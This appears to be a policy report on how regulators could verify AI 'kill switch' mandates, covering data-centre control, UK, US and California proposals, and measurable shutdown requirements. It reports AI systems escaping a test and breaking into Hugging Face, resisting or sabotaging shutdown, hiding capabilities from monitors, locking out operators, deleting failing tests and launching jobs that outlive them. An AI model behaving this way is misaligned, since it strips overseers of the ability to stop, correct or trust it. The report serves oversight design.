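# Verifying emergency shutdown mandates for AI compute facilities

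## What a shutdown mandate asks for, and what it would shut down

An emergency shutdown mandate is a legal duty to be able to stop an AI system, or the facility that runs it, and to do so when an authority orders it. The press and legislators usually call the mechanism a "kill switch". As of December 2026, most such duties exist only in bills and recommendations. The law professor Oren Perez found in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that no AI-specific instrument in the United States confers the power to halt a system already in operation.

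If a mandate passes and an operator tells the regulator that it can stop its AI systems on order, the regulator will need a way to check that claim. The operator has an incentive to make it whether or not it is true, and may never have used its shutdown mechanism for a real shutdown.

The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that take actions on computers on their own) escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives the break-in as a reason for the bill. A-Team Insight's *Why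 an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* describes an amendment on shutting down data centres that British MPs had already tabled by May.

### The facility and the parties who control it

An AI compute facility is a data centre, or a cluster of AI chips inside one, used to train or run AI models. The UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, defines a data centre service by its physical parts, which are a hall for the computing equipment and the electricity, cooling, security and resilience systems that support it.

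The hall contains racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Each rack holds servers, and each server holds several AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Vera Rubin rack draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts. Air can't remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and chillers outside the building expel the heat.

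A program called the scheduler tracks which machines are free and assigns each workload (a computing job such as a training run) to some of them. A network connects the chips to each other and the site to the outside world. When a machine fails, the software normally moves its work to other machines, a process called failover. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach as building resilience from unreliable parts, and contrasts it with that of the electricity industry, which tries to prevent its parts from failing at all. This resilience complicates a shutdown mandate, because if an operator switches off a few servers on a regulator's order, the same software may restart their work elsewhere unless someone has disabled failover first.

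Electricity enters from the grid at the point of interconnection. It passes through switchgear and an uninterruptible power supply, which bridges short outages. It then passes through a power supply in each rack and regulators on the circuit board, which lower the voltage to what the chip needs. Someone could cut the current at any of these stages, although backup power is designed to counteract such a cut.

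The people who could shut down a site mostly work for different companies. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because its arrangements are unusually well known. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts eight buildings with 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment, and estimates that the site has the computing capacity of about a million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Robb (2025) explains in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* that Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, while Crusoe builds the halls. Bisnow reports that the buildings stand on land held under a ground lease.

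| Party | What it controls | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and the software that serves the model to users | OpenAI |
| Cloud provider | The chips and servers, and customers' access to them | Oracle |
| Tenant | Its own workloads on the machines it rents | OpenAI |
| Building operator | The halls, the cooling and the power distribution inside the site | Crusoe built the halls |
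| Electricity suppliers | The grid connection and any generation on the site | Grid substations and on-site gas turbines; Lancium provides power infrastructure |

Who runs the scheduler depends on the contract. Some tenants rent bare machines and install their own scheduler, while others submit jobs to the provider's. A regulator has to find out which arrangement applies, because a company without access to the job list can't carry out an order to end a job. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a given cut-off mechanism, and note that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

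The parties may also be competitors. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of a large site called Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. If a regulator ordered SpaceXAI to cut off Anthropic there, it would probably want evidence from both companies about what had happened. At many sites, an outsider can't tell who the parties are. Epoch AI works largely from satellite images, which it says can leave the owner and user of the chips unclear, though building permits sometimes identify them. A regulator therefore needs a list of who controls what before it can verify a shutdown.

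### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips work through a huge body of data and adjust the model's weights step by step, for weeks or months. Mughees and colleagues give the example of Meta, which trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip handles its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others, so none can get far ahead. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a paper in favour of moving AI computing onto smaller local machines, puts this traffic at terabytes per second and concludes that training is "irreducibly centralized".

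A training run is usually one job in one known place. Epoch AI expected training at a single site to remain the norm for a couple of years, but thought that companies might spread a run over several sites to use spare electricity. A run is also fragile, because if enough of its chips stop, the rest sit idle until someone restarts the job from its last saved state.

Because the chips work in lockstep, they pause together to exchange results or save their progress. During these pauses, a site's electricity demand can fall within seconds from nearly full load towards an idle level of 20 to 25%, and recover just as quickly. A sudden drop in demand is therefore normal during training and doesn't by itself show that anyone has shut the site down.

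Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. One user's request does not depend on another's, so an operator can load the same weights onto many separate groups of chips and let each group serve its own users. Each running copy, called a replica, needs only enough chips to hold the model and keep up with its share of requests, which is far fewer than training took. Inference can therefore be spread across many smaller sites. Bashir and colleagues count a few dozen training sites and hundreds of inference sites. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) uses a one-megawatt site as its representative inference facility, which is less than an eight-hundredth of Abilene's power.

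Operators also build small sites, according to the same paper, because they put them in cities, close to users, where electricity is scarce. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) agrees that inference must stay near its users to answer them quickly. Epoch AI disagrees, at least for language models. It calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Self-driving cars and video games may be different, but Epoch AI seems right about chatbots and most agents. This is a problem for a regulator, because if distance hardly matters, a replica in another country can take over the users of one that has just stopped, and those users may not notice.

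*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the power to restrict training and the power to restrict inference as separate capacities. Once a dangerous model exists, stopping new training runs does not affect the copies already in service. A regulator also can't tell from the building which type of work it is doing, since Abilene was designed for both.

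### Three things that "shutdown" can mean

An order to "shut down the AI" could refer to a model, to a customer or to a building.

**Stopping one model** means ending every replica of it, wherever it runs, while other models carry on. The model's developer is the natural party to do this. Something close to it happened in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and had restored access by July 1, as Perez recounts. The order applied to the models rather than to any particular building. Withdrawing a model from customers does less than stopping it, because the developer can keep running the model for its own purposes. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), still in a House of Representatives committee in late November, lists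 stopping inference and terminating user access as separate actions, presumably for this or a similar reason.

**Stopping one tenant's computing** means cutting a customer off from the machines it rents. All the tenant's models and training runs there stop, while other tenants' keep running. This order suits cases where the regulator knows whose computing is causing harm but not which program, or doesn't trust the tenant to stop it. The cloud provider can suspend the account. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers a cruder method, unplugging particular chips or servers while the rest of the data centre keeps its power, with cameras or inspectors to check. Either way, the tenant may have machines with another provider, and if it sells AI services, all its customers served from that site lose them.

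**Stopping a whole site** means ending all computing there, in the extreme case by disconnecting both the main and backup electricity supplies. Outsiders can check this comparatively easily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests measuring the site's power draw, establishing what generators it has, and possibly using thermal imaging. However, a whole-site shutdown also stops any unrelated computing there. In July 2022, two data centres serving an NHS trust failed during a heatwave, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals, according to the UK government. A regulator who disconnected a mixed-use site would risk the same result. *Mechanisms* concludes that important non-AI computing should not share a site with AI chips.

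Feldgoise and colleagues observe that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, but the broadest intervention, cutting power to the whole building, is also the simplest to verify. A regulator needs evidence from inside the machines to confirm that one model has stopped while a hundred thousand surrounding chips keep running.

Confirming that one facility has powered down also proves little about whether a model has stopped running if it has copies elsewhere. Perez argues more generally that control over agentic AI is divided among many actors, so stopping an activity at one point may leave it running at another. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically if the system has stayed inside data centres, but they are unsure it is feasible at all once the system has spread to personal computers.

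### Showing it beforehand, confirming it afterwards

"Verification" is ambiguous too. It can mean checking before an emergency that a shutdown would work, or checking after a shutdown order that the operator obeyed. The AI Kill Switch Act covers both capability and compliance. It would require a company to "maintain a technical capability" to stop its system and, after an order, to confirm that it had carried the order out. The government would then verify compliance through audit, telemetry (automatic readings from the equipment), on-site inspection or other forensic review. The bill contains no matching requirement to test the capability in advance.

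A claim that a shutdown would work is a prediction based on designs, contracts, inspections and drills, and this evidence goes out of date. Abilene had two buildings in operation in March 2026 and, on Epoch AI's estimates, eight by November. A flawless drill in March would have tested only a quarter of the present site. Drills also tend to involve a known model, prepared staff and a working network, all of which might be missing in an emergency. Passing a test is evidence that the shutdown works under the test's conditions, so the regulator has to judge how closely those conditions resemble the emergencies it fears.

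Confirming a shutdown afterwards means establishing that the model, the tenant's jobs or the site's computing is no longer running. This is manageable for a single site, because the equipment is in a known place. Confirming that a single model has stopped means checking every place where a replica could be, so a truthful report from one data centre provides only a small part of the evidence needed. Feldgoise and colleagues include "How will the intervention be evaluated and verified?" among the questions that officials may have to answer when they issue a shutdown order. Some of the monitoring has to be in place well before the order, since a regulator can only consult a meter, a camera or a log if someone set it up in time.

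## What the proposed laws require

A regulator can demand only the tests and evidence the law allows, so a mandate's wording determines much of what anyone can verify. The most detailed texts so far are a British amendment aimed at data centres and an American bill aimed at companies that sell AI services. California has a recent set of recommendations and a bill that its governor vetoed in 2024.

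### Where each text stands

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the British text, a new clause numbered NC12, as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven other MPs as supporters: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The House of Commons had not considered the clause by June 3, 2026, and Lord Clement-Jones later put forward an amendment in the House of Lords. Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) that in September the government rejected calls for a kill switch, arguing that Britain would still face systems built in the United States.

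An amendment that the government opposes rarely becomes law. Even if this one did, it would only let ministers give themselves "last-resort powers" by regulation, and ministers who didn't want the powers could choose not to make the regulations.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, leaves officials less choice. The U.S. House bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, within 90 days of enactment, to issue a rule imposing the duty. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect networks and infrastructure. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies could face the duty three months before any official guidance on meeting it appeared.

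A second federal proposal is at an earlier stage. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the proposal includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

California came closest to enacting a mandate when its legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

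Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order on September 18, 2026, after a run of incidents involving AI agents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The order has much less legal force than the bill. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) instructs a state agency to report on whether a kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones) would be feasible and effective, and puts no duty on any developer.

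The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's proposals, which include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom has promoted the proposals as a blueprint for legislation. His successor, who takes office in January, has said he will work on the proposals with the legislature.

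No jurisdiction appears to have a general duty of this kind in force. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under the law, including requirements that large developers publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability, and the September order lists a kill switch among possible amendments to existing law.

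The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest to an emergency shutdown mandate. It lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it, but it doesn't require data centres to install or rehearse a cut-off mechanism.

### Who would have to comply

NC12 would impose duties on operators of data centres that train, deploy or operate AI systems. It sets no threshold for model size or operator revenue.

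The AI Kill Switch Act would bind a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offer that system to others through an online service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

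The amount of computation that meets the $100 million threshold changes with market prices. If cloud companies charge $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run the 16,000 chips that Meta used for Llama 3 for about 130 days. If the price fell to $1.50, the same computation would cost $75 million. A model just above the threshold could then fall outside the law, unless the Secretary fixed the price at the date of training.

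The revenue threshold delays the duty. A company that launched its first model in March 2027 and earned $600 million from it by December would not be covered until January 2028. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own use might never be covered. SB 1047's duty, by contrast, would have begun before training.

At OpenAI's site in Abilene, which company has to comply would depend on the party the law names. The AI Kill Switch Act would bind OpenAI, which runs models on the chips there and sells access to them, but not Oracle for owning the chips or Crusoe for building the halls. A cloud company could itself meet the Act's conditions if it earned enough from reselling a covered model. If Texas had a law like NC12, the duties would instead fall on whoever operates the data centre. NC12 defines an operator as "a person who operates a data centre", which could mean either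 the company that runs the servers or the one that runs the building.

Each approach leaves a different gap. NC12 would let a minister order the shutdown of a single AI system, but it puts the preparatory duties on data centre operators, who may be unable to see the list of jobs or stop a single model. The AI Kill Switch Act puts the duty on the party that can stop a single model, but it has no fallback if that party loses control. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Bambauer and Nguyen, Washington Examiner, 2026), which opposes the bill, opens with an imagined AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. Bambauer and Nguyen present this as the kind of science fiction that inspired the bill. The bill would handle such a case badly, because the locked-out developer would be the only company with a duty to act.

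SB 1047 dealt with this problem by placing duties on both developers and operators of large computing clusters. Operators had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer was buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The AI Kill Switch Act has no similar requirement. California's new recommendations would have companies develop protocols to shut down "their models", and the September order also concerns developers, so the state seems for now to have dropped the idea of binding data centres as well.

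### What they would have to be able to stop

The AI Kill Switch Act lists four actions that a company must be technically able to take:

- stop inference of the covered system;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down". The phrase must mean more than stopping inference and ending access, or it would add nothing to the list, but it could mean ending training runs, unloading the model from every machine or cutting power to the servers. The list doesn't mention training. SB 1047 was clearer, defining a full shutdown to include stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and any derivatives the developer controlled. CISA could settle this in its rule. Until it did, a company might reasonably believe it had complied if it could stop answering users,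 even if a training run continued.

The same bill would have the Secretary consider milder steps when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company could slow inference, reduce the computing power given to the system, disable one of its capabilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These options make sense for a model that hospitals or banks rely on, but they are harder to verify than a complete stop. For example, to confirm that a model is running at 30% of its normal rate, an inspector has to know the normal rate.

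The bill would also require a company that received an order to preserve the model weights, which investigators would need to find out what went wrong. Because someone could use the saved weights to start the model again, evidence that the computing had stopped on one day would not show that it was still stopped the next.

NC12 would let a minister direct the shutdown of a whole data centre or of AI systems "used or deployed" by one. The clause defines a system as used or deployed if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so a model still under development would probably not qualify. The minister could still shut down the data centre running that model, but only after establishing that an emergency existed, and the definition of an emergency also refers to a system that a data centre uses or deploys.

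### What would trigger an order

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that safety systems at refineries and chemical plants halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. The AI proposals all depend instead on an official's judgement that an emergency exists, and they differ widely in how much they guide that judgement.

NC12 requires the minister to have "reasonable grounds to believe" that three conditions hold. A relevant network or information system must have been compromised. An AI system in use at a data centre must have caused or contributed to the compromise, whether the system acted on its own or under someone's direction. The compromise must also pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. NC12 probably requires a compromised network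 because Sobel attached the clause to a cybersecurity Bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order when the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds of covered incident, all of which have to happen outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
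- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The thresholds for deaths and damage are high and fairly easy to apply, but the definition of loss of control sets a lower bar and is harder to apply. Its examples are serious, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or disobeying instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure, but the bill introduces them with "including", so they don't limit the definition. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a model over a deleted test, but the Secretary would still have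 the legal power to issue some kind of order.

The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test, so OpenAI could have argued that it arose in "structured testing" and was exempt. For the bill's purposes, the test probably ended when the agents left it, because the bill's definition of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) requires a controlled environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Under NC12, a minister could easily have shown that a network was compromised, but would have struggled to show that an attack on a site for sharing AI models posed a catastrophic risk.

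The proposed laws have a different gap when people misuse AI. California's September order was partly a response to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. If such an attempt had not yet killed anyone, NC12 would not apply, because no network would be compromised. The attempt would also fall below the American bill's threshold of ten deaths, so officials could act only by interpreting "loss of control" broadly enough to include a model that obeys a malicious user. The omission is strange because the same bill requires the Secretary to consider biological capabilities when deciding which companies to cover.

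California's proposal might cover that case because, according to the governor's summary, it requires only "an emergency". Johnson adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. If so, the state would first have to ask the company to act and conclude that it had refused. Bureau of AI describes California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" as matters of judgement rather than measurement, and argues that without clear criteria officials will have to decide under pressure.

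The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary could act sooner on information from another source, such as the victim of an attack. If only the company knew, a dangerous system could run for two weeks before the government heard about it, without the company breaking the law.

### Who gives the order, and how a company can fight it

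Both national proposals let a single minister order a shutdown. Under NC12 this is the Secretary of State, and under the AI Kill Switch Act it is the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. California's proposal gives the power to the state. None of the three requires a judge's approval beforehand, presumably because the sponsors think a court would take too long.

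The American bill lets a company challenge a shutdown order afterwards, on a tight timetable. Suppose the Secretary ordered a company to shut down its main model at noon on March 1, 2027. The company would have until noon on March 3 to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would have to stay off in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to respond, and if no response came, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days, until April 30, to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

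A mistaken order would cost a company that only just met the revenue threshold about $1.4 million a day in revenue from the system, or nearly $10 million a week. The largest developers would lose far more. The bill provides no compensation, and it doesn't state how long an order lasts or what a company must do to have it lifted.

Under NC12, officials who closed premises or turned systems off themselves would have to give written notice with reasons and tell the operator about its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. But this right would apply only when officials used their enforcement powers, which they could do if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the regulations, had broken them or might be about to. An operator that obeyed the original direction but thought it was wrong would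 presumably have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions in court, which is a weaker remedy.

Within seven days of a direction, the minister would have to send Parliament a report giving the reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The American bill requires a similar report to Congress but sets no deadline.

### What a company would have to test and prove

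The British proposal, NC12, has detailed requirements for preparation but almost none for proof. The American AI Kill Switch Act requires proof after a shutdown order but doesn't require any rehearsals beforehand.

NC12's regulations would have to cover four matters. Operators would need the technical infrastructure to carry out a shutdown, and secure channels through which the minister could reach them. The channels would need to be secure as well as fast, because anyone who could forge a shutdown order could use it to attack a data centre. Operators would also have to hold regular emergency exercises to ensure that they could receive a direction safely and carry it out. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before resuming work.

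The clause doesn't set how often the exercises must take place or require them to stop any real computing. A phone call and a checklist review might satisfy it. Operators would not have to send the results to anyone, unless the regulations added that duty. They also would not have to confirm that they had carried out a direction. The minister's report to Parliament would cover the direction and the reasons for it, but not necessarily the result. The clause does let officials turn systems off themselves, so the government would not always have to rely on the operator's word.

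Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out an order, but the bill sets no limit in hours. The company would also have to preserve its telemetry, which the Secretary could use to check the confirmation. The bill does not specify what the confirmation must contain, so a single sentence from the company's lawyer would be enough unless CISA's rule required more. The bill also exempts non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom-of-information laws. This would protect trade secrets and security details, but outsiders could seldom check the Secretary's conclusion.

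The duty to "maintain a technical capability" implies that the capability works, and CISA could perhaps require tests under that heading. Without such tests, a company could meet the duty on paper and learn during its first emergency that the mechanism was broken. Another provision makes this worse, because a technical defect that results in a violation does not count as one if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If an order arrived, the shutdown command failed because of a software fault, and engineers fixed the fault three weeks later, the company would have broken no rule on a literal reading. The sponsors may have wanted only to forgive minor slips, but the text doesn't distinguish them from a kill switch that doesn't work. Because the 30 days begin at discovery, a company also has little reason to look for defects.

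California's September executive order came closest to what a regulator would want. It asked for advice on requiring a kill switch and having an independent verification organisation check continually that it worked. The state would certify these organisations under a law signed that month. By November the wording had changed, and the Governor of California's summary of the report said companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. A protocol is a written procedure, so an auditor can verify that it exists, covers the right cases and names the right people without anyone using the switch. The summary separately calls for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, but a future bill would have to state whether that testing includes the shutdown itself.

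### The dispute over who should hold the power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) raise the main legal objections to the proposals. They argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the shutdown switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. They also note how much public fear lies behind the proposals, citing a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

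The problem with the AI Kill Switch Act is that the same official would determine whether an incident had occurred, choose the remedy, rule on the company's first appeal and verify compliance. The bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, requires consultation with other agencies, proportionality and a report to Congress, and it allows an appeal to a court. The report and the court appeal would come only after the system had stopped. These restraints would give little comfort to a company that feared a politically motivated order, particularly because the bill also requires the company to be able to cut off any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service.

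The sponsors explain what the switch turns off by pointing to the list of four actions and the milder steps that the Secretary must consider. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a single off switch, but it is incomplete while "shut down" is undefined. The objection about justification seems the strongest, because the definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover ordinary misbehaviour by an AI agent. Lieu and Moran could rightly answer that nobody can list in advance every way a system might go wrong, and that a narrow trigger might fail in the emergency it was written for. But they could keep the broad definition for milder measures and require evidence of serious danger before a complete shutdown.

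In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to issue an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. This complicates the case against giving officials a new shutdown power, since the government already has something close to it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode exposed enormous power over frontier AI with no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it. A statute with defined incidents and a right of appeal would improve on this. But nothing in the AI Kill Switch Act makes it the only route to a shutdown, so an official who couldn't establish a covered incident could still turn to export controls.

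Bambauer and Nguyen object to all kill switches, and argue in their title that one would cause doomsday rather than prevent it. A switch could do harm, for example, if an attacker took it over or if officials used it on a system that hospitals and power companies need. Sobel's clause requires secure channels to guard against the first danger. The American bill addresses the second by making the Secretary weigh the risk to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't require the mechanism to be protected from attack.

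*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) argues that US proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect the practical problem of how to do it. If a company refused to act today, the paper argues, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts. This criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act well. It would apply much less to NC12, which would have required operators to install equipment and practise using it, but NC12 has the least prospect of becoming law.

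### The texts compared

This table omits SB 1047 because it is no longer pending, and the SAFE AI Act outline because it has no published provisions on most of these points.

| | NC12 (UK) | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | November 2026 recommendations (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status, December 2026** | Proposed amendment; government rejected the idea in September | Bill; in House committee in late November | Recommendations; no duty in force |
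| **Who must comply** | Data centre operators | Companies offering large AI systems, with $500 million in revenue from them | AI developers |
| **What must be stoppable** | Data centres, or AI systems they use or deploy | Inference, all user access, individual accounts, and the system itself | The company's models |
| **Trigger** | Network compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | A covered incident, including loss of control | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
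| **Who gives the order** | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | State officials |
| **Testing beforehand** | Regular emergency exercises | None required | Independent safety testing; verified shutdown protocols |
| **Proof afterwards** | Incident report before restart; no confirmation of shutdown | Company confirms; Secretary verifies | Not specified in the governor's summary |
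| **Challenge** | High Court, against enforcement action | Petition within 48 hours, without suspending the order; appeals court within 60 days | Not specified in the governor's summary |

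## Turning the duty into a requirement that can be measured

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to "maintain a technical capability" to shut its system down, but that phrase sets no figure for an inspector to measure the capability against. A company that could stop every copy of its model in two minutes would comply, and arguably so would one that needed three days and the help of an engineer who was away. Neither company could clearly fail an inspection or prove that it had passed.

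Companies' own safety policies don't supply the figures. OpenAI's policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Perez points out that this policy and others like it assume the company can stop.

US federal security rules already contain a clause on emergency power cut-offs, and it has a similar weakness. The clause, reproduced in SPARTA's *PE-10*, requires an organisation to have a way of shutting off power in an emergency, but lets the organisation decide which systems this covers and where the switches go. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, does specify the location. Under its version, according to myctrl.tools' *PE-10*, the switches must be near more than one exit and have a label and a protective cover. An auditor can easily check the cover, but the clause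 sets no time limit.

Before engineers design an emergency shutdown system for a chemical plant or refinery, the standard IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003). It must state, among other things, the safe state that the plant has to reach, the response time, the means of manual shutdown and the requirements for resetting the system. A shutdown mandate could use the same approach and specify six quantities: scope, time to stop, completeness, persistence, independence and conditions for restart.

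An invented site with illustrative figures will make these concrete. It has 100 megawatts for computing, divided among 800 racks, each of which draws 125 kilowatts and holds 72 chips. One AI developer rents 760 racks. It serves its main model from 480 of them, with one replica on each rack, and uses the other 280 to train the model's successor. Other customers use the remaining 40 racks.

### Scope and the meaning of "stopped"

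The scope of a requirement is the set of models, replicas and sites it covers. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown is a good starting point, since it included training and derivatives as well as the model itself. At the invented site, that definition would cover all 760 of the developer's racks. A clause that mentioned only "deployed" models would leave out the 280 racks training the successor.

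The scope also has to keep up with construction. The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), has required operators to get the emergency valves on a new stretch of pipe working within 14 days. In a 2026 notice, PHMSA sided with industry groups that wanted longer and put the new limit at 90 days. That would be too long for AI facilities, because at this year's pace of construction in Abilene it would have left roughly two buildings outside the duty at any time.

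The clause then has to define the safe state. In the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, Ed Marszal, a consultant who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, advises engineers to look for the smallest set of actions that will remove a specific hazard. In his example of a furnace, closing the two valves on the fuel line prevents an explosion, while opening the vent valve is only part of an orderly shutdown.

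Cutting off users' access to an AI model may be enough if the hazard is a malicious customer. If the hazard is the model's own behaviour, a replica without users is still loaded on its chips and may continue tasks it has already begun. A stricter definition of shutdown would require the program to have ended and the weights to have been cleared from the chips' memory. Even this may not be enough for an AI agent, which, as A-Team Insight notes, may have launched jobs or passed instructions to other services that continue without it. The scope should therefore include those jobs.

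### Time to stop

PHMSA debated time limits at length when it wrote a rule on closing the valves around a burst pipe. Its *Valve Rule Fact Sheet* cites two slow responses, 95 minutes by the gas company PG&E and 18 hours by the oil pipeline company Enbridge. *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022) requires operators of new pipelines to close the valves "as soon as practicable" and within 30 minutes at most. The 30-minute limit makes the vague phrase enforceable, and the phrase discourages an operator that could finish in five minutes from taking 30.

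The 30 minutes begin when the operator identifies a rupture. PHMSA had also proposed a ten-minute limit for identification but dropped it after industry objected, so the 30 minutes start later if the operator is slow to recognise the rupture. A shutdown order can avoid this problem because timing can begin when the order reaches the operator's registered channel, whether or not anyone has read it, and end when the last covered computation stops.

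That interval covers the whole command path, meaning the people, messages and machines between the decision to shut down and the moment computing stops. The Alabama Public Service Commission's *Valve Rule Gas Only* (2023) similarly requires operators of valves that are closed by hand to count the time it takes to fetch tools, drive through heavy traffic at the speed limit, walk to the valve and shut it. An AI operator should also count the time it takes to wake an engineer.

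The time limit should depend on how fast the harm develops, which a regulator can't determine from past performance or a round number. PHMSA first proposed 40 minutes, and a safety group complained that the agency had justified the figure only by calling it reasonable. Trade associations objected that almost 60% of reportable ruptures in the 2010s had taken longer than that.

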